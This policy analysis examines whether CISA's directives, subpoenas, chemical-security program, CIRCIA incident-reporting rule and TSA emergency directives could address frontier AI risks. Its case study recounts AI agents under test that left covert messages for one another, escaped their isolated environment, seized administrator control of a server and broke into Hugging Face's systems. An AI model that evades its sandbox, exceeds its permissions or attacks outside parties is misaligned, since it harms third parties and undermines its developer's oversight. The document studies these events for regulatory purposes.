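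CISA held more than 80 outreach sessions, gave 17 agencies hands-on support, warned the agencies that were late and reported them to OMB. It could do little more, because although the law requires agencies to comply with directives, CISA cannot fine them or take them to court. The inspector general concluded that CISA "lacks the authority necessary to require full and timely implementation" of its directives. The audit made no recommendations, because CISA would need new legal authority to fix the problem.

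Congress gave the power to enforce CISA's directives to OMB rather than to CISA. OMB's director is responsible for holding agencies to account under FISMA and can do so through the budget, for instance by restricting an agency's technology funding.

OMB also has trouble getting agencies to follow its security rules. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Coalition Urges CISA to Mandate Federal OT Security*, government auditors found in September 2026 that only seven of 22 civilian agencies had fully met an OMB requirement to list their networked industrial equipment and smart devices, two years after the lists were due.

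None of this is strong evidence that similar orders to private companies would fail. A fine on a federal agency moves public money from one account to another, and a president unhappy with an agency can replace its head. A company facing a fine or a court order would have much more reason to comply. CISA's directives have never applied to companies, so they provide no test of this.

### A subpoena for finding the owner of a vulnerable machine

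CISA's subpoena does reach private companies. CISA often finds internet-connected machines that have a serious weakness and seem to control something important, but it can see only their IP addresses. The internet provider knows which customer is using an address, but laws and contracts often forbid it from telling the government without a legal order, so CISA could not warn the owner. Congress created the subpoena in a law that took effect on January 1, 2021. *Senate Report 116-242* described its purpose as warning the owners and operators of critical infrastructure.

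CISA can issue a subpoena only under narrow conditions, set out in the U.S. Code's *Domestic Security* title. It must have found a specific weakness in a system connected to the internet. It must also have reason to believe that the weakness relates to critical infrastructure and affects a kind of device that industry, business, science or government commonly uses there. Home computers, phones and household routers do not count. CISA must be unable to identify the system's owner by other means, and it must coordinate each subpoena with the Department of Justice.

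Even then, a subpoena can cover at most 20 devices and obtain only four categories of information about a customer:

- name;
- address;
- how long the customer has had the service, and what type of service it is;
- telephone number or other subscriber identity, including a temporary network address.

Congress took these categories from an older list in the law on electronic communications but left out records of when a customer was connected and details of how the customer pays. If a provider refuses to answer, the Department of Justice can ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena. CISA must notify the owner of the machine within seven days of receiving the customer's details. According to CISA's *Subpoena Process*, the notice must state that responding is voluntary. CISA therefore cannot force the owner of a vulnerable pump controller, for example, to fix it.

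CISA's *Privacy Review of Administrative Subpoenas* (2022) covers the first year in which the agency used these subpoenas. CISA began the process for 70 subpoenas in 2021 and had issued 47 by the end of the year, typically to internet providers. Privacy staff who did not normally work on the subpoenas checked all 70 requests. They found that each gave enough reason to believe that the weakness related to critical infrastructure and that CISA had taken all reasonable steps to find the owner first.

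This subpoena would not get CISA a frontier developer's test results, training records or logs of a model's behavior. CISA can use it only when it does not know whom to contact, and it already knows who developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic are. The subpoena also covers only security weaknesses in machines, and a dangerous ability in a model is not one. A lawyer could perhaps get around the second problem by pointing to a badly secured server at the developer, but the subpoena would still produce only a name, an address and some account details.

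The subpoena might help in the water utility case. If the model was exploiting a flaw in one brand of controller, and CISA found other controllers online with the same flaw, it could use the subpoena to identify their owners and warn them. The developer could still refuse to say what its model had done.

When Congress created the subpoena, it specified that the provision does not let any agency set new cybersecurity standards for privately owned infrastructure and does not require companies to carry out CISA's recommendations. It had included similar language in a 2014 law on CISA's predecessor. CIRCIA provides for a separate subpoena for covered entities that fail to report an incident.

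### The chemical security program

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, or CFATS, gave CISA its only broad power to regulate private companies. After September 11, officials worried that terrorists might blow up a chemical plant near a city or steal chemicals to make a weapon. In October 2006, Congress responded with a short provision in a spending law that gave the Department of Homeland Security six months to write security rules. Congress passed a fuller statute in 2014, and CISA took over the program in 2018.

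The program worked in stages:

1. The department published a list of more than 300 chemicals, with a threshold amount for most of them. A facility that held more than the threshold had to report it in an online survey called a Top-Screen.
2. Officials judged how much harm an attack or theft could cause. They released most facilities from further duties and placed the rest in four risk tiers, with Tier 1 the most dangerous.
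3. Each high-risk facility wrote a security plan to meet 18 performance standards, which covered matters such as fences, theft, cybersecurity and background checks on staff. The standards were stricter in the higher tiers.
4. Inspectors visited before the department approved a plan, and returned later to see whether the facility was following it.
5. A facility that fell short received a notice and then an order with a deadline. If it missed the deadline, the department could fine it up to $25,000 a day, before adjustment for inflation, or order it to cease operations.

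A performance standard specifies a result and leaves the method to the company. A plant had to be able to keep intruders away from its chlorine, but could choose its own mix of walls, guards and cameras. The 2014 statute barred the department from rejecting a plan for lacking a particular measure. This approach suits an industry whose plants differ widely, but it requires inspectors who can tell whether an unfamiliar arrangement works.

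The program also included an emergency power, the strongest CISA has had over private companies. If a violation or the risk of a terrorist attack created an imminent threat of death or serious injury, the Secretary could order a plant to reduce or stop its operations immediately, without a hearing.

The program had two serious weaknesses. First, it depended on companies to report themselves, and a fertilizer company in West, Texas, never told the department about its ammonium nitrate. The company's facility exploded in April 2013, killing 15 people. Second, the department was slow to review security plans. It issued its rules within about six months, as Congress had asked, but in 2013 government auditors estimated that it might need another seven to nine years to review the roughly 3,100 plans in its backlog. The department later simplified the process and cleared the backlog much sooner.

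Congress had never made the program permanent. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate, and the authority expired on July 28. The program covered about 3,200 high-risk facilities at the time. CISA could no longer require them to report their chemicals, admit inspectors or check their workers against the terrorist watchlist. It still offers them free advice through a voluntary program called ChemLock. As of early December 2026, Congress does not appear to have revived the mandatory program.

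### A similar program for model weights

If someone stole the weights of a dangerous model, most of the harm would fall on people outside the company that stored them, as with a theft of dangerous chemicals. The stages of the chemical program could apply to model weights roughly as follows.

| Chemical program | Possible equivalent for model weights |
|---|---|
| List of chemicals and threshold amounts | Models that took more than a set amount of computing power to train, or that showed dangerous abilities in tests |
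| Top-Screen survey | A declaration of every site that holds a full copy of the weights |
| Four risk tiers | Tiers based on the harm a thief could do with the model |
| Performance standards | Results such as preventing any one employee from copying the weights, and limiting how fast data can leave the site |
| Inspections | Visits, and attempts by government testers to break in |
| Order to cease operations | An order to take the weights offline until the company fixes the problem |

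The threshold would be harder to set than it was for chemicals, because a given amount of computing power produces a better model every year, while a ton of ammonium nitrate is about as dangerous as it was in 2007. Testing each model's abilities would be more accurate than relying on computing power, but someone would have to run the tests before officials could assign a tier, and a developer that wanted a lower tier would have little reason to test thoroughly.

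Weights are also much easier to move than chemicals. A developer can copy them to another data center over an ordinary network connection, so a list of declared sites could quickly go out of date. The law would probably have to place duties on the company as well as on each site, and divide them between the developer and any cloud provider that stores a copy. These duties would not protect weights that the developer has already published.

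Only a few companies train frontier models, so officials might have dozens of sites to inspect, or perhaps a few hundred if they counted every data center that runs the models for customers. That small number would be an advantage, because a backlog of thousands of plans would be unlikely.

Such a program would mainly address theft, which is an attack on an AI system. It could help a little with loss of control, because limits on outgoing data would also hinder a model that tried to copy itself elsewhere. But the chemical program never restricted what plants could make, so a copy of it would not restrict what developers could train. A developer could pass every inspection and still have a model break into a water utility through an internet connection the developer had deliberately given it.

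The emergency power could change that. In the chemical statute, it covered violations and terrorism. If Congress extended it to imminent threats from a model's own behavior, the Secretary could order a developer to shut the model down at once. This small amendment would expand federal power very greatly, and developers would surely fight it. They would have less reason to fight the fines, because a penalty of $25,000 a day comes to about $9 million a year, which is little money for a large AI company.

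CISA could not set up any of this under existing law. Reviving the chemical program would not be enough, because its statute covers only facilities that hold dangerous chemicals. Congress would have to pass a new statute, most naturally as an addition to the Homeland Security Act of 2002, which contains most of CISA's other powers. The statute would need to define which models it covers and authorize CISA to demand declarations, enter sites, enforce standards and stop operations. Congress can do this quickly and in a short provision when it is worried enough, as it did in 2006. Including an expiry date would risk another lapse like the one in 2023.

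### Staff, money and leadership

CISA would take on any new duty with far fewer people than it had in 2024. In June 2026, Federal News Network reported that CISA's staff had fallen from roughly 3,400 to 2,200 under the Trump administration. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told a House committee that the agency needed 2,800. In November, lawmakers heard that CISA was short nearly 1,000 people, which suggests it may have regained a couple of hundred by then. The White House's planned hires would bring it close to Mullin's figure if nobody else left.

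CISA has more work and fewer people to do it. The June executive order gave the agency a leading role in five initiatives, including a voluntary system for testing frontier models, and OMB had recently asked it to design a new approach to keeping security records across the government.

The administration has been inconsistent about CISA's funding. Its budget request for 2026 proposed cutting almost half a billion dollars from the agency's budget of about $3 billion. In late 2026, around the time the White House was planning to hire, senators were still questioning the nominee for CISA director about proposed cuts to the agency's budget and staff.

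That nominee, Michael LoSapio, a cybersecurity officer at the software company Palantir, was one of several who faced obstacles to confirmation, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. CISA has not had a Senate-confirmed director since Jen Easterly left in January 2025. Andersen was already acting director when the agency issued BOD 26-04. The White House also replaced Cairncross, who had helped lead its response to powerful new AI models, with Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer.

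Hiring inspectors for a weights program would be harder than one would expect from the overall numbers. The people who know how to protect a frontier model mostly work for the companies that CISA would be inspecting, and those companies can pay far more than the government. CISA can offer extra pay, but another inspector general audit, reported by ExecutiveGov, found that it spent more than $138 million on retention bonuses for cybersecurity staff between fiscal years 2020 and 2024 without directing enough of the money to the people it most needed.

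## Mandatory incident reporting, applied to the July 2026 Hugging Face breach

CIRCIA, the 2022 incident reporting law, imposes the only duty that Congress has given CISA to enforce on companies in every sector. Once CISA's final rule takes effect, many infrastructure companies will have to report serious cyber incidents to the agency within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. Congress passed the law after several damaging attacks, most notably the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline.

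In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. CIRCIA did not require either company to report the breach, because the final rule was not yet out. The breach is still a good test case for the proposed rule, because an AI system acted outside its developer's limits and harmed another company, and because OpenAI has published an unusually detailed timeline.

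### Who would have to report

The statute leaves most of the definition of a covered entity to CISA. It requires only that the organization belong to a critical infrastructure sector "as defined in Presidential Policy Directive 21", which Obama issued in 2013. That wording makes it unclear whether a sector that a president added later, such as one for AI, would count.

CISA's proposed rule, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), offers two ways for an organization in a critical infrastructure sector to become a covered entity. One is to exceed the Small Business Administration's small-business size standard for its industry. For software publishers, the limit was $47 million in revenue, according to the law firm Venable (2024).

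The other way is to meet one of 16 sector criteria, which apply to organizations of any size. A water system qualifies if it serves more than 3,300 people, for example, and a hospital if it has at least 100 beds. In information technology, an organization qualifies if it does any of the following:

1. knowingly provides or supports IT hardware, software, systems or services for the federal government;
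2. has developed, and still sells, licenses or maintains, software with certain sensitive attributes;
3. makes, sells or integrates components of operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment;
4. performs functions related to internet domain names.

Software falls under the second item if it, or a component it directly depends on, has at least one of these attributes:

- it runs with elevated privileges or manages privileges;
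- it has direct or privileged access to networking or computing resources;
- it controls access to data or operational technology;
- it performs a function critical to trust;
- it operates outside normal trust boundaries with privileged access.

This is a broad list, since a great deal of business software depends on some component that fits it.

According to CISA's *Covered Entity Infographic* (2024), these criteria apply to a company whatever sector it considers itself part of. But a company could still argue that it belongs to no sector at all, so the dispute over whether AI developers belong to the information technology sector could have legal consequences. According to Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates*, CISA's proposal relies on the old sector plans to describe who is in each sector. Many of those plans date from 2015, and they were not written to decide whom a regulation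 should cover.

CISA estimated that the rule would apply to 316,244 organizations, including 310,855 small entities, which include small towns and nonprofits as well as small businesses. Frontier AI developers would be a few unusual members of this group. They could easily afford to comply, because CISA put the average cost for a covered entity with one reportable incident at about $4,100.

### What counts as a reportable incident

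Under the proposed rule, a cyber incident is an event that "actually jeopardizes, without lawful authority," an information system or the information on it. A covered entity must report an incident if it leads to at least one of four results:

1. a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability in the entity's systems, as when an intruder reads, alters or blocks access to its data;
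2. a serious impact on the safety and resiliency of the entity's operations;
3. a disruption of the entity's ability to do business or deliver goods and services;
4. unauthorized access to the entity's systems or private information through a compromised cloud company, another outside provider or the supply chain.

All four concern harm to the covered entity itself. The definition is otherwise broad and rarely depends on the intruder's method or the system's importance. Some commenters had asked CISA to require reports only about critical systems, but it declined, partly so that companies would not have to work out in advance which of their systems are critical.

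The proposal excludes lawful government activity, such as a search under a warrant. It also excludes an incident that someone causes in good faith at the specific request of the system's owner, as hackers hired to test a company's defenses would. A threat to disrupt a system in order to extort money does not count by itself.

An incident is reportable only if the harm actually happens, so a phishing message that a filter blocks or a failed attempt to log in does not count. CISA acknowledged good policy reasons for requiring reports of imminent harm, as some other regulations do, but it read the statute as ruling this out because the agency may raise the threshold above the statutory minimum but not lower it. Under that reading, CISA could not use the final rule to make AI developers report near misses unless Congress changed the law.

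### Deadlines and records

The 72 hours start when a covered entity reasonably believes that a reportable incident has occurred, even if it has not confirmed the cause. A company that is slow to notice an intruder therefore gets a later deadline. The 24 hours for reporting a ransom payment start when the company pays, and it must report the payment even if the attack was too minor to report by itself.

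A report must describe the affected systems, the weaknesses the intruder exploited, the defenses in place and the company's response. The company must also include any information it has that could identify who was responsible. It must then promptly send CISA any substantial new information until it notifies the agency that the incident is over and resolved.

The company must keep the relevant records for at least two years after its last required report. These include logs, malicious software, messages exchanged with the attacker and any expert reports on the incident. For an incident involving an AI agent, "relevant log entries" would plausibly include records of the agent's actions. But the rule would not require a company to create records it does not already have, so a developer that keeps poor logs of its agents would have little to preserve.

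Some companies already report incidents to another federal agency, as many defense contractors do to the Department of Defense. They could skip the separate report to CISA if the two agencies have an agreement and the existing report is similar enough.

### From a request to contempt of court

If a company fails to report, the proposed rule gives CISA a fixed sequence of steps.

1. **Request.** CISA's director may ask the company for information if there is reason to believe that it did not report an incident or a ransom payment. A news story can be reason enough.
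2. **Subpoena.** If the company misses the deadline in the request or gives an inadequate answer, the director may issue a subpoena, but no sooner than 72 hours after serving the request. The director cannot delegate this decision. The company has seven days to appeal, and the appeal goes to the director.
3. **Civil action.** If the company does not comply with the subpoena, the director may refer the matter to the Attorney General, who can sue in federal court.
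4. **Contempt.** The court may order the company to comply and punish a refusal as contempt of court.

The proposal contains no fine for missing the 72-hour deadline. A company that said nothing, waited for CISA to ask and then answered in full might face no penalty. A company that sells to the government risks more, because CISA's director must refer failures that may justify barring it from federal contracts. Knowingly making a false statement in a report is a crime.

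This subpoena could obtain far more than the one CISA uses to identify the owners of vulnerable machines. The director could demand documents, data and written or spoken answers to find out whether an incident occurred and to assess its potential effects on national security. These could include a frontier developer's logs. But CISA could use the subpoena only against a covered entity that seemed to have had a reportable incident and failed to report it properly, so it could not use it against a developer that filed a full report on time.

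Congress also barred CISA from enforcing the reporting requirement against state or local governments. Cities and local authorities run many water systems. If a model broke into a city's water utility, the utility might well be required to report the breach, but CISA could not enforce that requirement.

Emil Sayegh, chief executive of the security company CyberSheath, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (2026) that the law would make CISA "a meaningful enforcement authority". CISA would have more authority than it does now, but a company that resisted at every step could probably delay complying for weeks, which is a long time to wait to find out what an AI agent is doing.

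### The wait for a final rule

The statute gave CISA two years to propose a rule and another 18 months to finish it. CISA published the proposal in April 2024 and missed the October 2025 deadline for the final rule. It then moved its target to May 2026, citing the number of comments and a wish to simplify the requirements, according to Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026).

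CISA decided to hold public meetings before finishing the CIRCIA rule. Covington's *CISA announces town halls to gather input on CIRCIA proposed rule* (2026) gives the original dates as March 9 to April 2. The main topics were which organizations the rule should cover, which incidents they should report, and how the rule should fit with existing reporting requirements. A lapse in Department of Homeland Security funding delayed the meetings until June 15–18, when more than 1,200 people took part.

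Members of Congress disagreed about the delay. Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, called the draft "not good" and said he was glad of the delay, according to Federal News Network's *CISA revives push toward long-awaited cyber incident reporting rules* (2026). He had wanted a single reporting rule to replace many, and feared that companies would instead get an additional one. The House Appropriations Committee was worried about the delays and urged CISA to publish the rule promptly after reviewing the feedback.

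CISA also missed its next target of publishing the final rule in September 2026. It sent the rule to the White House for review on October 1. Two days earlier, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). The text was not public, and Wiley Rein wrote on October 6, in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026), that it was unclear how much CISA had changed the rule.

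On November 11, the rule was still under review and its contents and effective date were unknown, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). CISA had released a more detailed reporting form two days earlier, but private companies don't have to use it. Congress created the reporting duties through CIRCIA, which became law in March 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026), National Law Review expected the duties to begin in early 2027, nearly five years after the law was enacted.

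What follows therefore applies the 2024 proposal, and the final rule may give different answers.

### How the breach unfolded

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security weaknesses. It ran them as agents, programs that pursue a task through many steps, in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. It had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents attacked Hugging Face, without being told to, while looking for material that would help them solve the test. An unreleased research model was responsible for much of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest.

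OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives these dates:

- **May:** Agents in training runs began leaving messages for one another on an internal server whose purpose was to supply software packages. By May 26 some had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet, and an OpenAI team noticed disallowed access around that time.
- **June 26–27:** Agents in a hacking test gained administrator control of the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Staff traced the activity to the test and advised that they did not need to stop it.
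- **July 4–5:** The server failed under the agents' activity. Staff investigated, found signs of an administrator-level compromise and took the server offline.
- **July 7:** After making repairs, OpenAI resumed its hacking tests.
- **July 8:** Agents reached the public internet.
- **July 11–13:** Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems.
- **July 16:** Hugging Face disclosed a breach.
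- **July 19–20:** OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own network, concluded a day later that this was probably connected to the breach, and told Hugging Face.
- **July 21:** OpenAI made its part in the breach public.

Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered it was responsible for the breach when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that they were already revoked.

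OpenAI published its report on August 26. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organizations, released a 91-page analysis the same day. OpenAI had asked them to examine only July 7 to July 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The account of May, June and early July therefore relies mainly on OpenAI's own statements.

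### Whether both companies were covered entities

OpenAI would almost certainly have been a covered entity. Its revenue is far above any small-business limit, it supplies ChatGPT to federal agencies, and its coding agents have direct access to computing resources. Its only real argument against coverage would be that it belongs to no critical infrastructure sector, but the information technology sector is better read to include companies that sell AI models.

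Hugging Face is a much smaller company, so it is less certain that it would have met the size test. But it would probably have qualified anyway, because it maintains widely used software for running AI models, and such software normally has direct access to a computer's resources or depends on something that does.

JFrog, the software company that makes the package server, might well have been a covered entity too. But OpenAI was running its own copy, and nothing in its account suggests that the agents harmed JFrog's systems. JFrog would have had nothing to report, because a flaw in a company's product is not an incident at that company.

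### Which company experienced an incident

Hugging Face clearly suffered a substantial loss of confidentiality, because the agents obtained credentials for its live systems and downloaded four private collections of code.

OpenAI's position is less clear, because its own software caused the harm on its own computers. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that nobody acted "without lawful authority", because the company owned the server, ran the test and had given the agents a password to it. The lawyers could also invoke the exclusion for incidents caused in good faith at the owner's request, since OpenAI had asked the agents to hack.

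These arguments are weak. OpenAI had asked the agents to attack the targets in the test, which did not include the package server. The password was for downloading software, but the agents obtained administrator powers that nobody had given them. In its discussion of the rule, CISA treats an employee who gains unauthorized administrative access as a possible cause of a reportable incident, and an agent that exceeds its permissions is in much the same position. OpenAI's summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), acknowledges that its models "compromised parts of OpenAI's internal research infrastructure".

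Still, the phrase "lawful authority" was probably written with people in mind. The definitions do not address whether an AI agent can lack authority on its developer's own machines, and a company could use that uncertainty to justify not reporting.

If the events at OpenAI count as incidents, they were probably substantial ones. CISA said that even brief access to privileged credentials could be a substantial loss of confidentiality, and the agents had administrator control for more than a week.

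### When the 72 hours would have started and ended

| Company and event | 72 hours begin | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: staff trace an alert to the hacking test | June 27, on a strict view | June 30 |
| OpenAI: staff find the administrator-level compromise | July 5 | July 8 |
| Hugging Face: staff discover the intrusion | Between July 11 and July 16 | Between July 14 and July 19 |
| OpenAI: staff detect new suspicious activity and link it to the breach | July 19 or 20 | July 22 or 23 |

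Counting the deadline from June 27 is probably too strict, because the deadline depends on what the company reasonably believed. The agents had already taken control of the server by then, but staff had not yet found evidence of it. They had that evidence by July 5.

The report on that compromise would have been due on July 8, the day the agents reached the internet again and three days before they began breaking into Hugging Face. CIRCIA seems unlikely to have prevented the breach, because on July 8 OpenAI thought it had repaired the problem, and the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the agents' messages to one another. The report would have described one damaged server that was already offline. CISA might have used it to warn other companies running the same product, but would have had little reason to call Hugging Face.

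Hugging Face's deadline is uncertain because OpenAI's report does not include when Hugging Face noticed the intrusion. Even if Hugging Face noticed on the first day, its own report would have been due on July 14, a day after the agents' break-in ended. If it noticed only shortly before its public disclosure, CISA might have received the report on July 19, when neither company knew who was responsible. Hugging Face would have had to send an update naming OpenAI once it found out.

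OpenAI's part in the breach was already public by its last deadline, but the report would have given CISA technical details that the first announcement may have lacked.

The final rule could change some of these results. In 2024 CISA considered removing the size test, but OpenAI would still be a covered entity because it sells to the government. Limiting the rule to critical systems would matter more, because OpenAI could then argue that a server for its researchers is not critical. If that argument succeeded, the July 8 report would no longer be required.

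### What the duty leaves out

The proposed rule places the duty to report on the organization whose systems are harmed. OpenAI would have had to report the damage its agents did to its own research systems on their way out, but not what they did to Hugging Face. If the agents had instead used an internet connection that OpenAI had deliberately given them, and had left its systems intact, only Hugging Face would have had to report, and it did not know whose agents they were until July 20. Similarly, if a model broke into a water utility, the utility would have to report the intrusion, but the developer would not, even if it knew exactly what its model had done.

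Much of the earliest warning in this case would also have fallen outside the rule. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026), OpenAI traced the behavior to more than two months before the breach. When the agents first built their message system in May, they used credentials OpenAI had given them and did not need to exploit any flaw. They were evading the test environment's intended isolation, but they had probably not jeopardized any system in the rule's sense. The internet access of May 26 did involve a flaw, so it is a closer case, but OpenAI could still argue that the effects were not substantial.

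OpenAI also would not have had to report a dangerous test result, because a model that solves every hacking exercise its developer sets inside a secure environment has caused no harm. That result may be more important to the government than a typical data breach, because it shows what the model could do if someone stole it or it escaped. Mandatory reporting of such results would require a different law, such as one of the proposals to make AI laboratories notify the government of dangers they discover.

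Finally, a company that reports an incident does not have to stop what caused it. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on July 7, two days after it found the compromise and one day before its report would have been due. CIRCIA would have allowed this. After receiving the report, CISA could have asked OpenAI to wait but could not have ordered it to.

### Whether reports would help other authorities act

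The best argument for CIRCIA is that other powers depend on facts that agencies often lack. CISA can tell federal agencies to disconnect a product in an emergency only if it knows of or reasonably suspects a threat. Prosecutors need evidence, and Congress rarely acts on a problem that nobody has described to it. Reports from several utilities might also show CISA that a single model was behind all their intrusions.

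The duty to keep records may be more useful for AI than the reports. A developer's logs could be the only reliable account of why an agent did what it did, and the developer may have no commercial reason to store them for long. Keeping them for two years would give an investigator with stronger powers time to ask for them.

However, under the proposed rule, federal and state agencies generally may not use information obtained solely from a report to regulate the company that filed it. They also may not use the report as evidence in court. These restrictions are meant to encourage companies to be candid and are a reasonable tradeoff, but an agency would have to obtain the same facts in another way before it could penalize a careless developer.

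The restriction has important gaps. Agencies may use reports when writing general cybersecurity rules or responding to a specific threat of death, serious injury or serious economic harm. Information that CISA obtains by subpoena has no such protection, so the director may pass it to prosecutors or regulators. This gives companies a good reason to report before CISA has to ask.

A skeptic could point out that OpenAI disclosed a great deal without any legal duty. Its 37-page technical report includes embarrassing details, such as the advice in June to let the test continue, and few companies would disclose as much in a form on CISA's website. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew on that report to describe the signs the company had missed.

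But OpenAI decided when to publish and what to include, and it limited the outside review to a week that began two days after staff found the compromised server. Under the proposed rule, OpenAI would have had to report that server to CISA by July 8, almost two weeks before its first public statement. The public might have learned less from that report than from OpenAI's own publications, because CIRCIA reports are exempt from freedom of information requests.

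## TSA's pipeline security directives as a precedent for emergency mandates

Within three weeks of the ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline in May 2021, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the DHS agency that screens airline passengers, imposed reporting duties on pipeline companies. It could act that fast because Congress had given it an emergency power 20 years earlier. Similar reporting duties under CIRCIA have been pending since 2022.

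### From guidelines to mandates in 19 days

TSA has been responsible for security in every mode of transportation, including pipelines, since Congress created it in 2001. A 2007 law required it to review the security plans of the 100 most critical pipeline operators and to inspect their critical facilities. Congress also authorized TSA to regulate pipeline security that year, according to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Department of Homeland Security Unveils New Cybersecurity Measures for Critical Pipelines*, but the agency relied on voluntary guidelines until 2021.

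The fullest public account of what followed comes from a House hearing in November 2024. In *Impacts of Emergency Authority Cybersecurity Regulations on the Transportation Sector*, TSA officials Gorman and Lorincz (2024) defended the agency's emergency orders, and representatives of the gas and rail industries criticized them. Kimberly Denbow of the American Gas Association, who had worked with TSA since its creation, praised the earlier voluntary approach. TSA's first pipeline guidelines, issued in 2010, dealt mainly with physical attacks. The agency expanded their cybersecurity content after Chinese hackers broke into gas pipeline companies between 2011 and 2013. TSA staff also visited operators to discuss their security plans, and Denbow described these visits as cooperative exercises rather than inspections.

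That approach needed officials who understood pipelines, and TSA did not always have them. According to Denbow, a reorganization around 2012 cut the agency's pipeline security branch from 14 people to one. TSA later rebuilt the staff to 39.

On May 8, 2021, Colonial announced that it had halted its pipeline because of ransomware, software that locks files until the victim pays. The attack disrupted supplies of gasoline and other fuels along the East Coast, as DHS's *Ratification of Security Directive* (2021) recounts. Colonial carried roughly 45 percent of the East Coast's fuel, and 5,500 miles of pipeline stayed shut for days, according to ITPro's *TSA amends cyber security requirements for pipeline operators*.

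TSA issued its first pipeline security directive, Pipeline-2021-01, on May 27, 19 days after Colonial's announcement. It was mainly about reporting incidents. On July 19 TSA issued Pipeline-2021-02, which required specific protective measures.

TSA could base most of the reporting directive on existing work. It already had guidelines, so it could order companies to compare their practices with them. It also knew which operators mattered most because of the 2007 law.

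### How the emergency power works

A federal agency normally has to publish a draft rule and consider public comments before it can bind a company, which often takes years. Under 49 U.S.C. 114(l)(2), part of TSA's founding law, the agency can follow a much shorter procedure in an emergency:

1. TSA's administrator determines that a directive "must be issued immediately in order to protect transportation security".
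2. The administrator issues the directive without public notice or comment and without the prior approval of the Secretary of Homeland Security. Executive orders that require a cost-benefit analysis do not apply.
3. The companies that TSA has designated must comply by the deadlines in the directive. They may send in comments, but commenting does not delay it.
4. The Transportation Security Oversight Board reviews the directive. If the Board does not ratify it, it lapses after 90 days.
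5. If the Board ratifies it, the directive can last for up to a year. TSA can then issue a new version, which goes back to the Board.

The Board's seven members come from the departments of Homeland Security, Transportation, Justice, Defense and the Treasury, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and the National Security Council. Because all seven represent the executive branch, the Board is a check on TSA but not on the president. By the time of the 2024 hearing, it had ratified every cybersecurity directive TSA had issued for pipelines and railroads.

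Dates in DHS's *Ratification of Security Directives* (2025) suggest that the Board works quickly. It ratified the first pipeline directive in 37 days and each later one through 2024 in about four weeks. DHS was much slower to inform the public, announcing the June and August 2024 ratifications in this notice in January 2025.

The Board has also made renewal easier. When it ratified the 2024 versions, it authorized TSA to extend each one past its expiry date if the text stayed the same. The administrator would only have to determine that conditions warranted an extension, document the decision and notify the Board.

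TSA's fines are small. In 2021 its guidance allowed up to $11,904 per violation of its surface transportation security rules, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2021). A company that ignored a directive would presumably commit many violations, but the total would still be minor for a large pipeline operator.

### What the two pipeline directives require

The reporting directive has changed little since 2021. In the version that took effect in May 2024, TSA's *Security Directive Pipeline-2021-01D* (2024), operators have three duties:

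- They must name a cybersecurity coordinator and at least one alternate, so that TSA and CISA can reach someone at any hour. Each must be a U.S. citizen who is eligible for a security clearance.
- They must report cybersecurity incidents to CISA within 24 hours of identifying them. The original limit was 12 hours.
- They must compare their practices with TSA's voluntary guidelines, identify any gaps, and give TSA a plan and timeline for closing them.

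Pipeline operators must report far more under TSA's directives than companies would under the proposed CIRCIA rule. TSA's definition of a reportable incident includes events that are "reasonably likely" to jeopardize a system, and anything an operator is still investigating as a possible incident, even if the cause turns out to be harmless. This covers some near misses, which the CIRCIA proposal leaves out. But TSA accepts incomplete reports if the operator sends missing details within 24 hours of learning them.

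The protective directive has changed much more. The original version required specific measures against ransomware and a yearly review of each company's network design by an outside firm, according to a second DHS notice, *Ratification of Security Directive* (2021), published that September. Since July 2022, operators have instead had to achieve four results, which TSA (2022) describes roughly as follows:

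- **Segmentation:** if intruders take over the office network, the equipment that runs the pipeline can keep operating safely, and the reverse.
- **Access control:** unauthorized people cannot get into critical systems.
- **Monitoring:** the company continuously looks for threats and corrects anomalies.
- **Patching:** the company installs security updates in good time, starting with the ones that reduce risk most.

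Each company chooses its own methods and writes them into an implementation plan. Once TSA approves the plan, the company must carry it out, and inspectors check the company's compliance against it.

The company must also keep a plan for responding to incidents and practice it at least once a year. It must have a third plan for testing whether its defenses work. Each year, TSA approves the testing plan and receives a report of the results.

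### The objections to the first version

The pipeline industry considered TSA's original protective directive a failure. Denbow told the hearing that the early directives were a textbook case of what a regulator should not do. She said the protective directive contained "unattainable" measures and deadlines, and that complying would have made many pipeline systems more vulnerable. Gas utilities, long-distance gas pipelines and oil pipelines use different equipment, so a measure that helps one can disrupt another.

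A trade association has an interest in saying so, and Denbow's written testimony includes no example of a pipeline that became less secure. But TSA's own officials largely agreed with her. Gorman and Lorincz testified that the agency's initial approach was "too prescriptive" and had made it harder for companies to respond to new threats. The cybersecurity news outlet The Record also reported that a backlash from operators had forced TSA to make the rules more flexible.

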